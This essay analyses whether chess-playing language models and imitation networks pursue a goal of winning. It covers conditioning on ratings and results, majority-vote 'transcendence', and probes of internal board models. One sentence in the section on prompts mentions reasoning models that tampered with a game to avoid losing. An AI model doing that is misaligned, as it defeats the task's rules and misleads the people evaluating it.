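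A conventional engine would have done equally well both times. It uses only the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts such as castling rights and repeated positions. *Chessformer* (2026) notes that these make up the full state of the game. Stockfish does not choose a different move because someone blundered a queen twenty moves ago. The result also makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's model was secretly consulting an engine, as one reader of the pseudonymous blogger dynomight bet.

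Carlini gave two possible explanations. The model may have treated the absurd moves as evidence of weak players and predicted the kind of move weak players make. Or it may no longer have tracked the positions of all the pieces correctly after that sequence.

What a bad move implies about a model's goals depends on why the model played it. If the model found the winning move but played a worse one because the players seemed weak, it was not trying to win. If it had lost track of the board, the test doesn't show whether it was trying to win, because even a grandmaster who wants to win a blindfold game can miss a mate after forgetting where a bishop is.

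The explanations also make different predictions. If the model is predicting weak play, it should still make legal, natural-looking moves and fail mainly on puzzles that weak players find hard. An ordinary bad game should affect its play in much the same way as an absurd one. If the model has lost track of the board, it should make more illegal moves, along with moves that would be good if one piece stood elsewhere. Strange moves should make it play worse even if they are strong, and a description of the current position should restore most of its performance.

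Carlini's results could not distinguish between the two explanations, because the sequences were both confusing and full of blunders, and the scoring treated illegal and weak moves alike. Both could also be true.

Other behavioural evidence is mixed. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, and the model then played legally to the end in 71 of them, so it clearly does not lose track of the whole board whenever a game starts strangely. But a model that is wrong about a single piece will usually still make legal moves, even though that error can easily make it fail a puzzle. Acher could not measure how well the model played in these games because the random moves usually left one side far ahead.

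Another forum post, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, reports experiments from the winter of 2023–24 with the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained for conversation. The model was markedly better at choosing moves in games between players rated 1800 or more than in games between players rated below 1400. Real games between weak players are much less bizarre than proofgame's, so this favours the idea that the model adapts to the players. However, weak players also reach different positions, which may be harder to follow or to play, and only Carlini's test kept the position the same.

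A language model may play badly in a strange game because it has lost track of the board, which it must infer from the moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) found that a language model trained on moves got worse when it could see only part of the game's history, although chess itself requires only the current position. An unusual sequence of moves could therefore plausibly cause errors in the inferred position.

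The training data is another reason to doubt that the model simply imitated weak players. According to an OpenAI paper quoted in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024), the chess games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI used the same filter for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which we don't know, the model would have seen few examples of very weak play to imitate, though it could still have learned about bad moves from other text or from good players' poor games.

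Some researchers now treat the question as settled. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), summarizing earlier work, describes language models as adapting to the quality of the moves they are given, so that weak or implausible moves lead to worse continuations. This describes the behaviour accurately, but confusion could also cause it. Deciding between the explanations requires checking whether a model's internal representation of the board is still correct when it plays badly. Later work on smaller networks found internal signs that they represent odd openings as weak play.

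### Why chat models played worse

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most people use chat models, which are built for conversation. In 2023 and 2024 these were much worse at chess, even the ones newer than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher estimated GPT-4's rating at about 1300, and it made an illegal move in about a third of its games against Stockfish. In November 2024, dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish, and Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the one surprise among poor players.

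A week later dynomight had a partial explanation, which Willison summarises. A game record is natural input for a completion model, but putting the same game into a conversation makes the moves much worse. GPT-4o, a chat model, played much better when the prompt included three examples of a game so far with a valid next move, and when it had to repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. The repetition put an ordinary game record right before the move it had to predict. With these changes GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

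The experiments of 2023–24 found something similar. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did better when it received the moves in one block than in alternating messages, and further training on chess moves did not close the gap. Even with its best prompts, it made illegal moves about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent or less for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. But when it made a legal move with one of these prompts, Stockfish's evaluations showed no clear difference in quality between the two models' moves.

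The post argues that a person would play about equally well in either format, because people picture the board and then look for a good move on it. This is a fair point about how narrow the model's skill was, but, like a lost board, it doesn't help much with the question of goals. A chess player who reads an unfamiliar notation badly will make illegal moves and lose, however much they want to win. The result is more useful for showing that a model can have far more chess ability than it displays, so a bad move is weak evidence that it could not find a better one.

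### Playing strength in 2026

Language models have since become much stronger, mainly because they now write out long chains of reasoning before they move. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had 44 models play against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The reasoning models won 45 percent of their games on average, and the others won less than 1 percent. Many games ended in draws or because a model failed to follow the instructions. The strongest model they rated against an engine, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, reached only 758 on the chess.com scale.

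By November 2026, the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models, at 2243. That is the level of a strong club player, although the rating is based on 13 games and has a margin of error of about 200 points either way.

| Model | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 1996 | 61 |
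| Claude Fable 5.2 (high reasoning) | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 1072 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 645 | 68 |

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best model on the list that moves without reasoning first, more than three years after its release.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had each pair of leading models from early 2026 play 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated more than 1,000 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models always chose the Sicilian Defence on their own, the researchers also started games from 20 popular openings, none of them strange in the way the Bongcloud is. The ranking stayed much the same.

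These newer models are poor evidence about what prediction alone produces. Their developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve how they solve problems and follow instructions. If such a model tries to win, the aim could come from either stage. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions too. But its response to the Bongcloud suggests that it still behaved largely as a predictor on game records.

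The prompts add a further difficulty because they often state the aim. A popular ChatGPT prompt described it as a grandmaster whose "goal is to win as quickly as possible". Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) asks for the best next move in each of 100 positions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models in their poker games to maximise their expected winnings, because without this instruction a model might reasonably play to protect its money or to entertain. A model that pursues a win after such a prompt may just be following instructions. This may be true even of the reasoning models that have tampered with a game to avoid losing.

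Modern tests also tend to leave out the move history, which made Carlini's puzzles informative. Epoch AI and Kolasani and colleagues give the model only the current position, so it can't infer from earlier moves who is playing. *ChessArena* (2025) tested one model both ways and found that adding the move history changed its results by only 1 to 5 percent. A system that works from the position should behave this way, whether its goal is to win or it has only been asked for a good move.

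## Asking a predictor for a stronger player or a won game

A model that gets only the moves of a game has to infer the players' strength from them. A developer can also supply this information directly, by putting the players' ratings in front of every game during training and then entering any rating when the model plays. In this method, called conditioning, the developer adds information about a game and the model predicts games that fit it. Developers have conditioned chess models on ratings, descriptions of a playing style and the result of the game.

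### Ratings

McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a family of nine networks, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Each network was trained to predict the moves of Lichess players around a different rating, from 1100 to 1900. The paper found that weakening an ordinary engine, the obvious alternative, does not make it play like people of any particular level.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a program's first choice was the move a person had played. For the least skilled of three groups of players, Stockfish matched 36.2 percent of moves at the weakest of three settings and 36.9 percent at the strongest, so making it weaker did not make it more human. The Maia network for players rated about 1100 matched 51.5 percent of this group's moves, but only 45.9 percent of the most skilled group's. The network for players rated about 1900 matched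 48.5 percent of the least skilled group's moves and 53.2 percent of the most skilled group's.

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one, which receives the ratings of both the player and the opponent. The separate networks had given erratic predictions across ratings. One network might predict that players at its level find the right move, while the network for the next level up predicts that they miss it and the one above that predicts that they find it. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1 percent of cases for the original Maia networks and 27 percent for Maia-2. This is a strict test, since a small dip anywhere on the rating scale counts as a failure.

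*Chessformer* introduced Maia-3 in 2026, using a network design that a top engine also uses. Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1 percent of human moves on a standard test of blitz games, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. Unlike Maia-2, which receives only the current position, Maia-3 also receives the previous seven. This history can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, and it substantially improved Maia-3's accuracy.

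### Allie

Allie is closer to the transcript-only models, because it reads a game as a sequence of moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, with no engine evaluations and no reward for winning. Each game starts with two tokens for the players' ratings. Training learns one vector (a list of numbers) for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and the token for a rating k is a mixture of the two:

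e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

A player rated 1750 gets equal parts of each. This lets the model learn from games at every rating together, instead of learning separately what each of 2,500 numbers means.

Besides the next move, Allie predicts how many seconds a person would think about it and who will win. Its predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones at 0.70. It also treats resignation as a possible move, and resigns when this is more probable than any legal move and it predicts an almost certain loss. It resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where people had resigned, and in only 0.1 percent of those where they had played on. A program whose only goal was to win would never resign, because resigning gives up any chance of winning. Human players resign because they also care about their time and about courtesy, and Allie imitates their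 resignations as well as their moves.

Allie learned to estimate who will win from the results of its training games alone. Its estimates predicted results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations, and sometimes better, possibly because Allie also had the players' ratings. Allie has a model of winning, but the researchers had to add a separate output for it and train that output on results, so this does not show that a model trained only on transcripts would form one. The plain version of Allie picks moves by sampling from its predictions of what a person would play, and no rule makes those moves follow its estimate of who will win.

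The researchers then added a search procedure that tries out continuations and favours those that Allie estimates are most likely to win. One version searched equally long at every move, and another searched longer where Allie predicted a person would think longer. They tested all the versions on Lichess in 7,483 games against 2,412 people, setting Allie's rating to match each opponent's.

| Program | Average gap from opponents' ratings | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
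|---|---|---|---|
| Maia network nearest in rating | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with equal search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Changing the rating tokens alone moved Allie's strength by about 1,000 points. But when set to play at 2500, Allie played at about 2136 and scored only 11 percent against opponents rated above 2400. Adding adaptive search closed the gap. It also made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated above 2300, which suggests that these players calculate in ways that a single pass through the network does not reproduce. The researchers wrote the search procedure themselves, and it is the part of the finished program that looks for wins.

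### A model that ignored the ratings

A model may not use the ratings in its training data. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes ChessGPT-Base, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on chess books, forum posts and millions of games whose headers gave the players' ratings. The researchers asked it for the next move at different stated ratings and scored its choices by how often such moves had led to wins. Random moves would score about 50.

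| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

The margin of error is about one point each way, so the model played no better as a grandmaster than as a beginner. Feng and colleagues suggest that it learned an average policy for all ratings because their training method put too little emphasis on the headers.

ChessGPT-Base may have played like the average of its data regardless of the header. That would fit its low scores better than a steady effort to win, so the header's lack of effect doesn't show that the model had a fixed aim.

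### Requests in words

Two systems from 2026 accept a description instead of a number. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. They kept its weights fixed and trained additional layers to adjust its output to fit a text description, such as one giving the players' ratings and the opening. On a test with such descriptions, the original network's first choice matched 39.2 percent of human moves, and with the added layers it matched 55.9 percent. Allie, which could use the ratings but not the rest of the text, matched 53.9 percent.

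UniMaia's move probabilities changed fairly smoothly as Siu and Istead raised the rating in the prompt. But at ratings far below those in the training games, its play partly returned to a stronger level. Siu and Istead attribute this to the original network, which had learned from an engine's games. The system is sensitive to small changes in wording, and they tested it only on recorded positions, not in live games.

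*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a network that responds to requests about style. Badanin first trained it to predict moves in 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Language models then wrote about 30 million descriptions of how one player had played in a game, based on the moves and on measured features such as castling and sacrifices. Badanin trained the network to predict each player's moves from these descriptions. A last round of training made the moves more probable with the right description than with one from a different game, but did not reward the network for winning.

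Against Stockfish, CHSM8 castled queenside in 13 percent of games without a prompt, and in 94 percent when prompted to do so and attack with its pawns. Prompting it to trade queens early raised the share of games with the queens off the board by Black's 20th move from 23 to 66 percent. Naming a famous player had a smaller effect. The network's first choice matched 55.5 percent of a player's moves with that player's name in the prompt, and 53.7 percent with someone else's.

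How the text enters the network strongly affects how well the model follows it. An early version compressed the whole description into one vector, and when it was asked to castle queenside, only 39 percent of its castling moves were queenside. A later version could use each word separately, and the figure rose to 97 percent even before the last round of training. A weak response like that of ChessGPT-Base can therefore come from a model's design.

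Asking CHSM8 to "play badly on purpose" or to play like someone rated 800 had no measurable effect on its strength. Every player with a description in the training data was rated at least 2200, so the network had never seen such a request paired with weak play. It did play worse when the prompt named specific bad habits. Its rating fell from 1794 without a prompt to 1637 when Badanin told it to bring its queen out early and push random pawns, and to 1605 when he told it to move instantly and ignore every threat. The network had learned which moves go with which descriptions without learning to aim for a loss on request.

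A single network can play weakly or strongly, cautiously or recklessly, depending on a few tokens at the start. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of winning as often as possible, since a program with that goal would have no reason to lose a piece because the header gives its rating as 1100. A chess teacher can also play down to a pupil's level without losing the ability to play for a win, but the teacher has set aside the goal of winning for the moment. If the network is like the teacher, the rating header controls whether it pursues that goal.

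This evidence is limited, though, because players rated 1100 are trying to win too. A different rating header changes how well the network plays but doesn't show what it is playing for. The same is true of most requests about style, and of experiments in which researchers change a network's skill by editing its activations. Only a request to lose specifies a different aim, and CHSM8 had no training that would let it respond to one.

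### Conditioning on a win

The most direct way to ask a predictor for a win is to write the result before the moves. Noever and colleagues did this in 2020 with the Chess Transformer. Each line of their training data began with "1-0", "0-1" or the mark for a draw, followed in some versions by the players' ratings. To ask for a White win, a user could then start a new game with "1-0" and let the model choose White's moves. Noever and colleagues did not report whether this made the model play better, but we can calculate what a perfect predictor would do.

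Let P(m) be the probability that the players in the records make the move m in some position, and let P(win | m) be how often they go on to win after it. There are two ways to write the probability that a player both makes the move and wins:

P(m) P(win | m) = P(win) P(m | win).

Dividing by P(win), which is the same for every move, gives

P(m | win) ∝ P(m) × P(win | m).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A predictor told that the player won therefore multiplies each move's popularity by how often the move leads to a win.

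Suppose that players choose move A 90 percent of the time and then win half their games, while they choose move B 10 percent of the time and then win 80 percent. The products are

A: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

B: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

They add up to 0.53, the share of all these games that the players win. Given a win, the probability of B is therefore 0.08/0.53, or about 15 percent.

| How the program chooses | Probability of B | Chance of winning |
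|---|---|---|
| Predicts the players | 10% | 53% |
| Predicts players who won | 15% | 54.5% |
| Picks the move most likely to win | 100% | 80% |

The last column assumes that play after the chosen move goes as it did in the records. Conditioning on a win shifts the predictor toward B, the better move, but only slightly, because most people who won from this position played A. If nobody in the records had ever played B, its probability would remain zero however good the move was. A program that always plays its most probable move would choose A in the first two cases, so the header would not change its move.

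The header also does little to improve the predictions, so a real network may not learn to use it well. In this example, knowing whether the player won lowers the average loss only from 0.325 to 0.308 nats.

### The opponent's moves

A header that gives White the win also affects the moves predicted for Black. Suppose Black blunders in one game out of ten and otherwise finds a sound reply. White wins 90 percent of the time after the blunder and 40 percent after the sound reply. The same formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the blunder and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the sound reply, a total of 0.45. Given that White won, the probability of the blunder is 0.09/0.45, or 20 percent, up from 10 percent.

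Predicting worse moves from Black when the header says "1-0" is correct, because people who lose have blundered more often than average. Planning a game this way is wishful thinking, because wanting to win as White is no reason to expect worse moves from Black, and the header doesn't affect how a real opponent plays. If a program uses such a model to play Black with "1-0" in the header, the model predicts the moves of someone who lost. Acher used this header in the games GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played as Black, which may have made the model look a little weaker than it was.

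The formula also raises the probability of gambles that worked because opponents made mistakes. For example, a trap might lose to one precise reply that most people miss, so that players who set it win 60 percent of their games, while those who play a solid move win 50 percent. Conditioning on a win makes the trap more likely. Against an opponent who always finds the reply, the trap loses every time, so a player trying to win would stop setting it. A model with the opponent's rating in the header can partly correct for this, since the trap will have a worse record against strong players.

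CHSM8 shows something similar, though the prompt specified a style of play rather than a win. Human players won 53.8 percent of the training games in which they sacrificed material. When Badanin told the network to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, its rating against Stockfish fell by about 150 points. He thinks this happened because speculative sacrifices fail against an accurate engine. The network may also have sacrificed in positions where a person would have calculated and decided against it.

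### What the wider research found

The same method exists outside chess. In 2021 Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences of actions and the reward each one earned. When given a high reward, the network predicts the actions that would go with that reward. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues explain in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) why this can go wrong even when every prediction is perfect.

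In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described one problem that arises when the people in the records knew something that the records leave out. Douglas and colleagues give the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. A model trained only on the trades learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades by itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a profit, because it treats its own choice as evidence of the expert's knowledge.

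Chess records show the moves but not the players' calculations. A grandmaster who sacrifices a rook has usually checked that the attack works, so the sacrifice in the record is good evidence of a winning position. If a model makes the same sacrifice because it looks like a move a winner would play, its later confidence that it is winning isn't based on that calculation.

Another problem concerns later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so picking them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses. Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. The probability of starting with a diamond and winning is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, because the player must pick two more diamonds by luck. The probability of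 starting with a heart and winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So two thirds of the winners started with a heart, and a model conditioned on winning will also start with a heart two thirds of the time.

Here, conditioning on a win lowers the probability of the best first move from one half to one third. The model would have played the rest correctly, because every winner who started with a diamond picked two more. But its first choice reflects how badly the players in the records continued. The chess equivalent is a sound sacrifice that needs five accurate follow-up moves. If most people who try it go wrong, it has a poor record, and a model conditioned on winning will avoid it even if it could find all five moves. A player trying to win would consider how well they could play the continuation themselves.

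Letting the model play and then training it again on its own games helps. More data of the same kind does not, since the predictions are already correct. In the card game, the conditioned model starts with a diamond one third of the time and then always wins. A new model trained on these games and conditioned on winning starts with a diamond half the time. Repeating the process raises this to two thirds, then four fifths. In the chess example, each round multiplies the odds of B by 1.6, provided that the chances of winning after each move stay the same. The probability of B is 15 percent after one round, about 54 percent after five and 92 percent after ten.

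Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible policy in the limit. Retraining also reduced both problems in their experiments with Decision Transformers on simple games. But the repeated training is a form of reinforcement learning, because it makes the model's own winning moves more likely. A model trained only on transcripts has not had this training, and writing a result at the top of the game doesn't change that.

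## How an imitator can outplay everyone it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on game records that played better than everyone in those records. They argue that the extra strength comes from always choosing the most common move, which removes many of the players' mistakes. If they are right, a model that outplays the people it learned from need not be aiming at something they were not, or pursuing the win more effectively than they did.

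### Models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues made three training sets from about a billion Lichess games played in 2023, with players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a network with 50 million parameters on each set, without ratings or rewards. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

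To make the networks' ratings comparable with the players', the researchers first had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against the Maia networks on Lichess. These games put the three levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 on the Lichess scale.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always picks its most probable option, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Another passage in the paper gives the 1000 model a rating of about 1450. Even at that lower rating, its expected score against a player rated 1000 would be 0.93, making it a heavy favourite against the best players in its training data. The 1500 model only matched the best players in its data. At higher temperatures, none of the models outplayed the best players in its data.

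Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights. The difference in strength between the two settings therefore comes from how the program picks a move from the network's predictions. If the 1000 model has a goal of winning at a temperature of 0.001, it also has that goal at a temperature of 1, where it plays no better than the players it learned from.

Some of this difference could come from illegal moves, which are more likely at high temperatures. But the quality of the moves also improved at low temperature. In positions from 100 games against Stockfish's lowest tested level, the 1000 model's move was Stockfish's first choice 22.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 29.6 percent at 0.001. Stockfish's average estimate of the model's chance of winning after its move rose from 37.8 to 40 percent. The gain was uneven, exceeding 5 percentage points in some positions.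 Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder at a key moment, so avoiding a few such blunders could change the result of a game.

Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several language models on reading-comprehension questions, where there is no opponent to beat.

### Why the most common move can be better

Suppose that k players are equally likely to have made any move in the records, and that R₁, …, Rₖ measure how good each player's moves are on average. A network that has learned the average of their move probabilities and samples from it has an average move quality of

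R = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k.

Sampling from the network is like picking one of the players at random before every move. An average cannot be greater than the largest number in it, so the network cannot beat the best player.

This proof covers the quality of single moves in a fixed set of positions, and whole games can turn out differently. If one player is perfect in the opening but always loses the endgame, and another has the opposite strengths, each loses every game. A program that picks one of them at random for the opening, and again for the endgame, gets the right player both times in a quarter of its games and wins those. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out sampling as a way to produce a stronger player, although sampling didn't produce one in the experiments.

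Even on a single move, the most probable choice can be better than the best player's. In a blog post, Zhang and Malach describe a complete beginner playing in front of an auditorium of players rated 1000, who all shout the move they would make. Each player blunders now and then, but they rarely all blunder at once, so the beginner can play better than anyone in the audience by choosing the loudest suggestion.

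Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10 percent of the time. Every player gets the position wrong 60 percent of the time, but the best move is still four times as common as any other, so a program that picks the most common move always plays the best one. The program can do this without evaluating the move or even representing that the game can be won.

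The networks in the experiment predict one character at a time, which can distort this vote. If the best move is a queen move and the six bad moves are all knight moves, the next character has a 60 percent chance of being "N". At a temperature near zero, the network will then move a knight.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an imitator can outplay a single player who usually finds the best move and otherwise moves at random, because the most probable move is then always the best one. With several players, each can be an expert in one kind of position and play randomly in the rest. Suppose ten such players face a position with 40 legal moves, only one of them good, and just one player understands it. The good move gets an average probability of 12.25 percent and every other move gets 2.25 percent, so an imitator that picks the most probable move plays the good one even though nine of the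 ten players are guessing.

### When most players make the same mistake

Years before *Transcendence*, the researchers behind Maia noticed that their networks played better than the people they imitated. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the network for 1100-rated players to playing a committee of them, which averages out individual mistakes but still makes many human-like blunders. In one position, the networks predicted that players rated below about 1500 would choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A network that predicts this move as the most likely will also play it.

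Zhang and Malach estimate this network's rating at about 1500, and *ChessArena* puts it at about 1600. In the tests of Allie, however, it performed at only about 1250 against players rated 1100.

Suppose 55 percent of players in some position make the same losing capture, while the other 45 percent find the winning move. A program that always plays the most common move blunders every time, so it does worse than a player picked at random. If the program instead searched for a win, and searched far enough ahead, it would play the winning move no matter how many people had missed it.

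A temperature of T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applied to whole moves, this gives the following probabilities of playing the best move in the two examples:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 47% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the program more decisive, whether or not the crowd is right. Looking for a win would help in both cases.

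Real players do share blunders. When a person made a terrible one, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25 percent of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would have made those blunders too.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Among amateurs on an online chess server, the blunder rate depended more on the position than on the player. An extra 600 rating points did not make up for a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of legal moves that were blunders. In a few common endgames with a forced win, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

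These results show that errors cluster in certain positions, but not that players make the same error in them. A vote can still succeed in a difficult position if people make different errors. The Maia result is better evidence of shared blunders, because the network had to predict the exact move.

Picking the most probable move can also discard a good move that is almost as probable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a much stronger network that had learned to imitate an engine's search. It solved 93.9 percent of 100,000 puzzles, and in 71 percent of its failures the right move was its second choice.

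### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think that the 1500 model didn't outplay its sources because its data was less diverse. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes additional scattered mistakes, and a vote can remove those mistakes. But a player rated 1500 also doesn't understand some things that a player rated 2000 does. If most players at that level misunderstand a position in the same way, their vote will be wrong too.

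To check this, they sampled a million games from each training set and found the positions in which players had made more than 100 recorded moves. They measured how unpredictable those moves were by their entropy, adjusted for the number of legal moves. The moves were most varied in the 1000 set and least varied in the 1500 set, as the explanation requires.

However, this is weak support for it. Positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, and an opening position may have several good moves, so players can choose different moves without making mistakes. Choices also become less varied when players improve and agree on the right move, and the measure can't distinguish this from agreement on a mistake. There were also only three training sets.

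All three models ended up near 1500, but a later test suggests that networks of this size can play better. Badanin had the base version of CHSM8, trained on games by players rated at least 1800, play 200 games each against the 1500 model and Karvonen's network. All the networks played their most probable legal move. CHSM8 beat the 1500 model by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a lead of 363 rating points. It beat Karvonen's network by 123 wins to 34, with 43 draws, a lead of only 166 points.

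Karvonen's network has about as many parameters as the 1500 model and also reads games one character at a time, yet it did much better against the same opponent. A network of this size is therefore not limited to the 1500 model's level. Karvonen's network probably did better because its training games included players rated above 1500, although other differences in training may also have contributed.

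Taking the most probable move does not make every imitator stronger than the players it learned from. It works like a vote among those players that removes careless mistakes, and strong players make fewer of them. Badanin further trained a version of CHSM8 on Hikaru Nakamura's games, and its rating against Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850. Both versions are far weaker than Nakamura. Allie needed search to match the strongest players it imitated.

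### Combining what different players know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers studied other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained GPT-2 on short texts about fictional people and places, written by simulated authors who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 authors who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but close to 20 percent when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Choosing the most probable answer again acts as a vote over scattered errors, here in a setting without an opponent.

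A model can also do well when most authors share a misconception, provided that people write more often about things they understand. Suppose that two chess players each know one opening perfectly and always go wrong in the other's. If both openings come up equally often, each player gets half the positions right. But if 90 percent of the recorded games in each opening come from the player who knows it, a network that samples from the records gets 90 percent right and beats both players, even without lowering the temperature. The theorem about averages doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all players contribute equally to every position. With enough specialised authors, Abreu and colleagues reached nearly perfect accuracy this way, even when each author knew only 1 percent of the facts.

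Combining facts was harder when no single author knew all of them. For example, one author might know where a person was born, and another might know that country's currency. A larger model correctly answered 34 percent of questions that required both facts, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on word frequencies. It exceeded 60 percent when it could write down the intermediate step. Similarly, a chess network might combine ideas from different players into a move that none of them would have found. That would be more than a vote among the players, but it would not require a goal of winning.

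### What the vote leaves open

A chess network cannot choose its move in most middlegame positions by counting which moves players made, because nobody in its data has reached those positions. It may rely on familiar patterns or work out which moves win, and its most probable move could be the same either way. The training records included game results, and Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal states partly separate positions by who is winning, so it may well have a model of winning.

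The experiments therefore undermine the argument that a model must have a goal because it outplays everyone it learned from, though they don't show that these networks had no such goal. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results show the removal of errors and provide no evidence that the model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

A more informative test would use positions in which most players at the training level make the same blunder. If the network regularly found the winning move there at a temperature near zero, a majority vote among the players would not explain it. Researchers would need another explanation, such as the network learning from the minority who understood the position or calculating which moves win. If the network repeated the blunder, the result would be harder to interpret, because a player who wants to win can make the same mistake.

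## What has been found inside models trained on game records

Researchers can rarely tell from a move alone how a network chose it, so they also examine the numbers the network computes while predicting. Since 2022 they have found models of the board and of the players' strength inside networks trained only on game records. There is much less evidence that these networks also represent winning.

### Reading and editing a network

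Karvonen trained a network called Chess-GPT on the records of 16 million Lichess games. For each character of a record, the network computes a list of 512 numbers, called activations, and passes it through 16 layers. Each layer uses the numbers to compute an adjustment and adds it to them. The network predicts the next character from the final list.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the position from the network's activations. The probe for the square f7, for example, computes 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest score. The moves determine the true board, so a researcher can adjust the weights on one set of games and check the answers on another. Karvonen used 10,000 games for each step, none of them from the network's training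 data.

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. If the activations only stored the earlier moves, a large enough probe could work out the board from them, even though the network had never computed it. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by testing them on networks with random weights. On an untrained version of Chess-GPT, the probes still read 74.7 percent of squares correctly, so an accuracy has to be well above that to mean much. Even information that the network does compute may have no effect on its predictions.

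To test whether this information affects the network's predictions, researchers intervene by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different board position. They leave the text of the game unchanged and let the network finish its prediction. If it now predicts moves that fit the altered position, those activations affect its choice of move.

### A board model without anyone trying to win

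Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs change to the mover's colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. The records list only the squares where players put discs, so the network has to infer every change of colour.

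The researchers generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, then trained a network on them. In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they picked one of the four possible first moves and trained another network without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The second network's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

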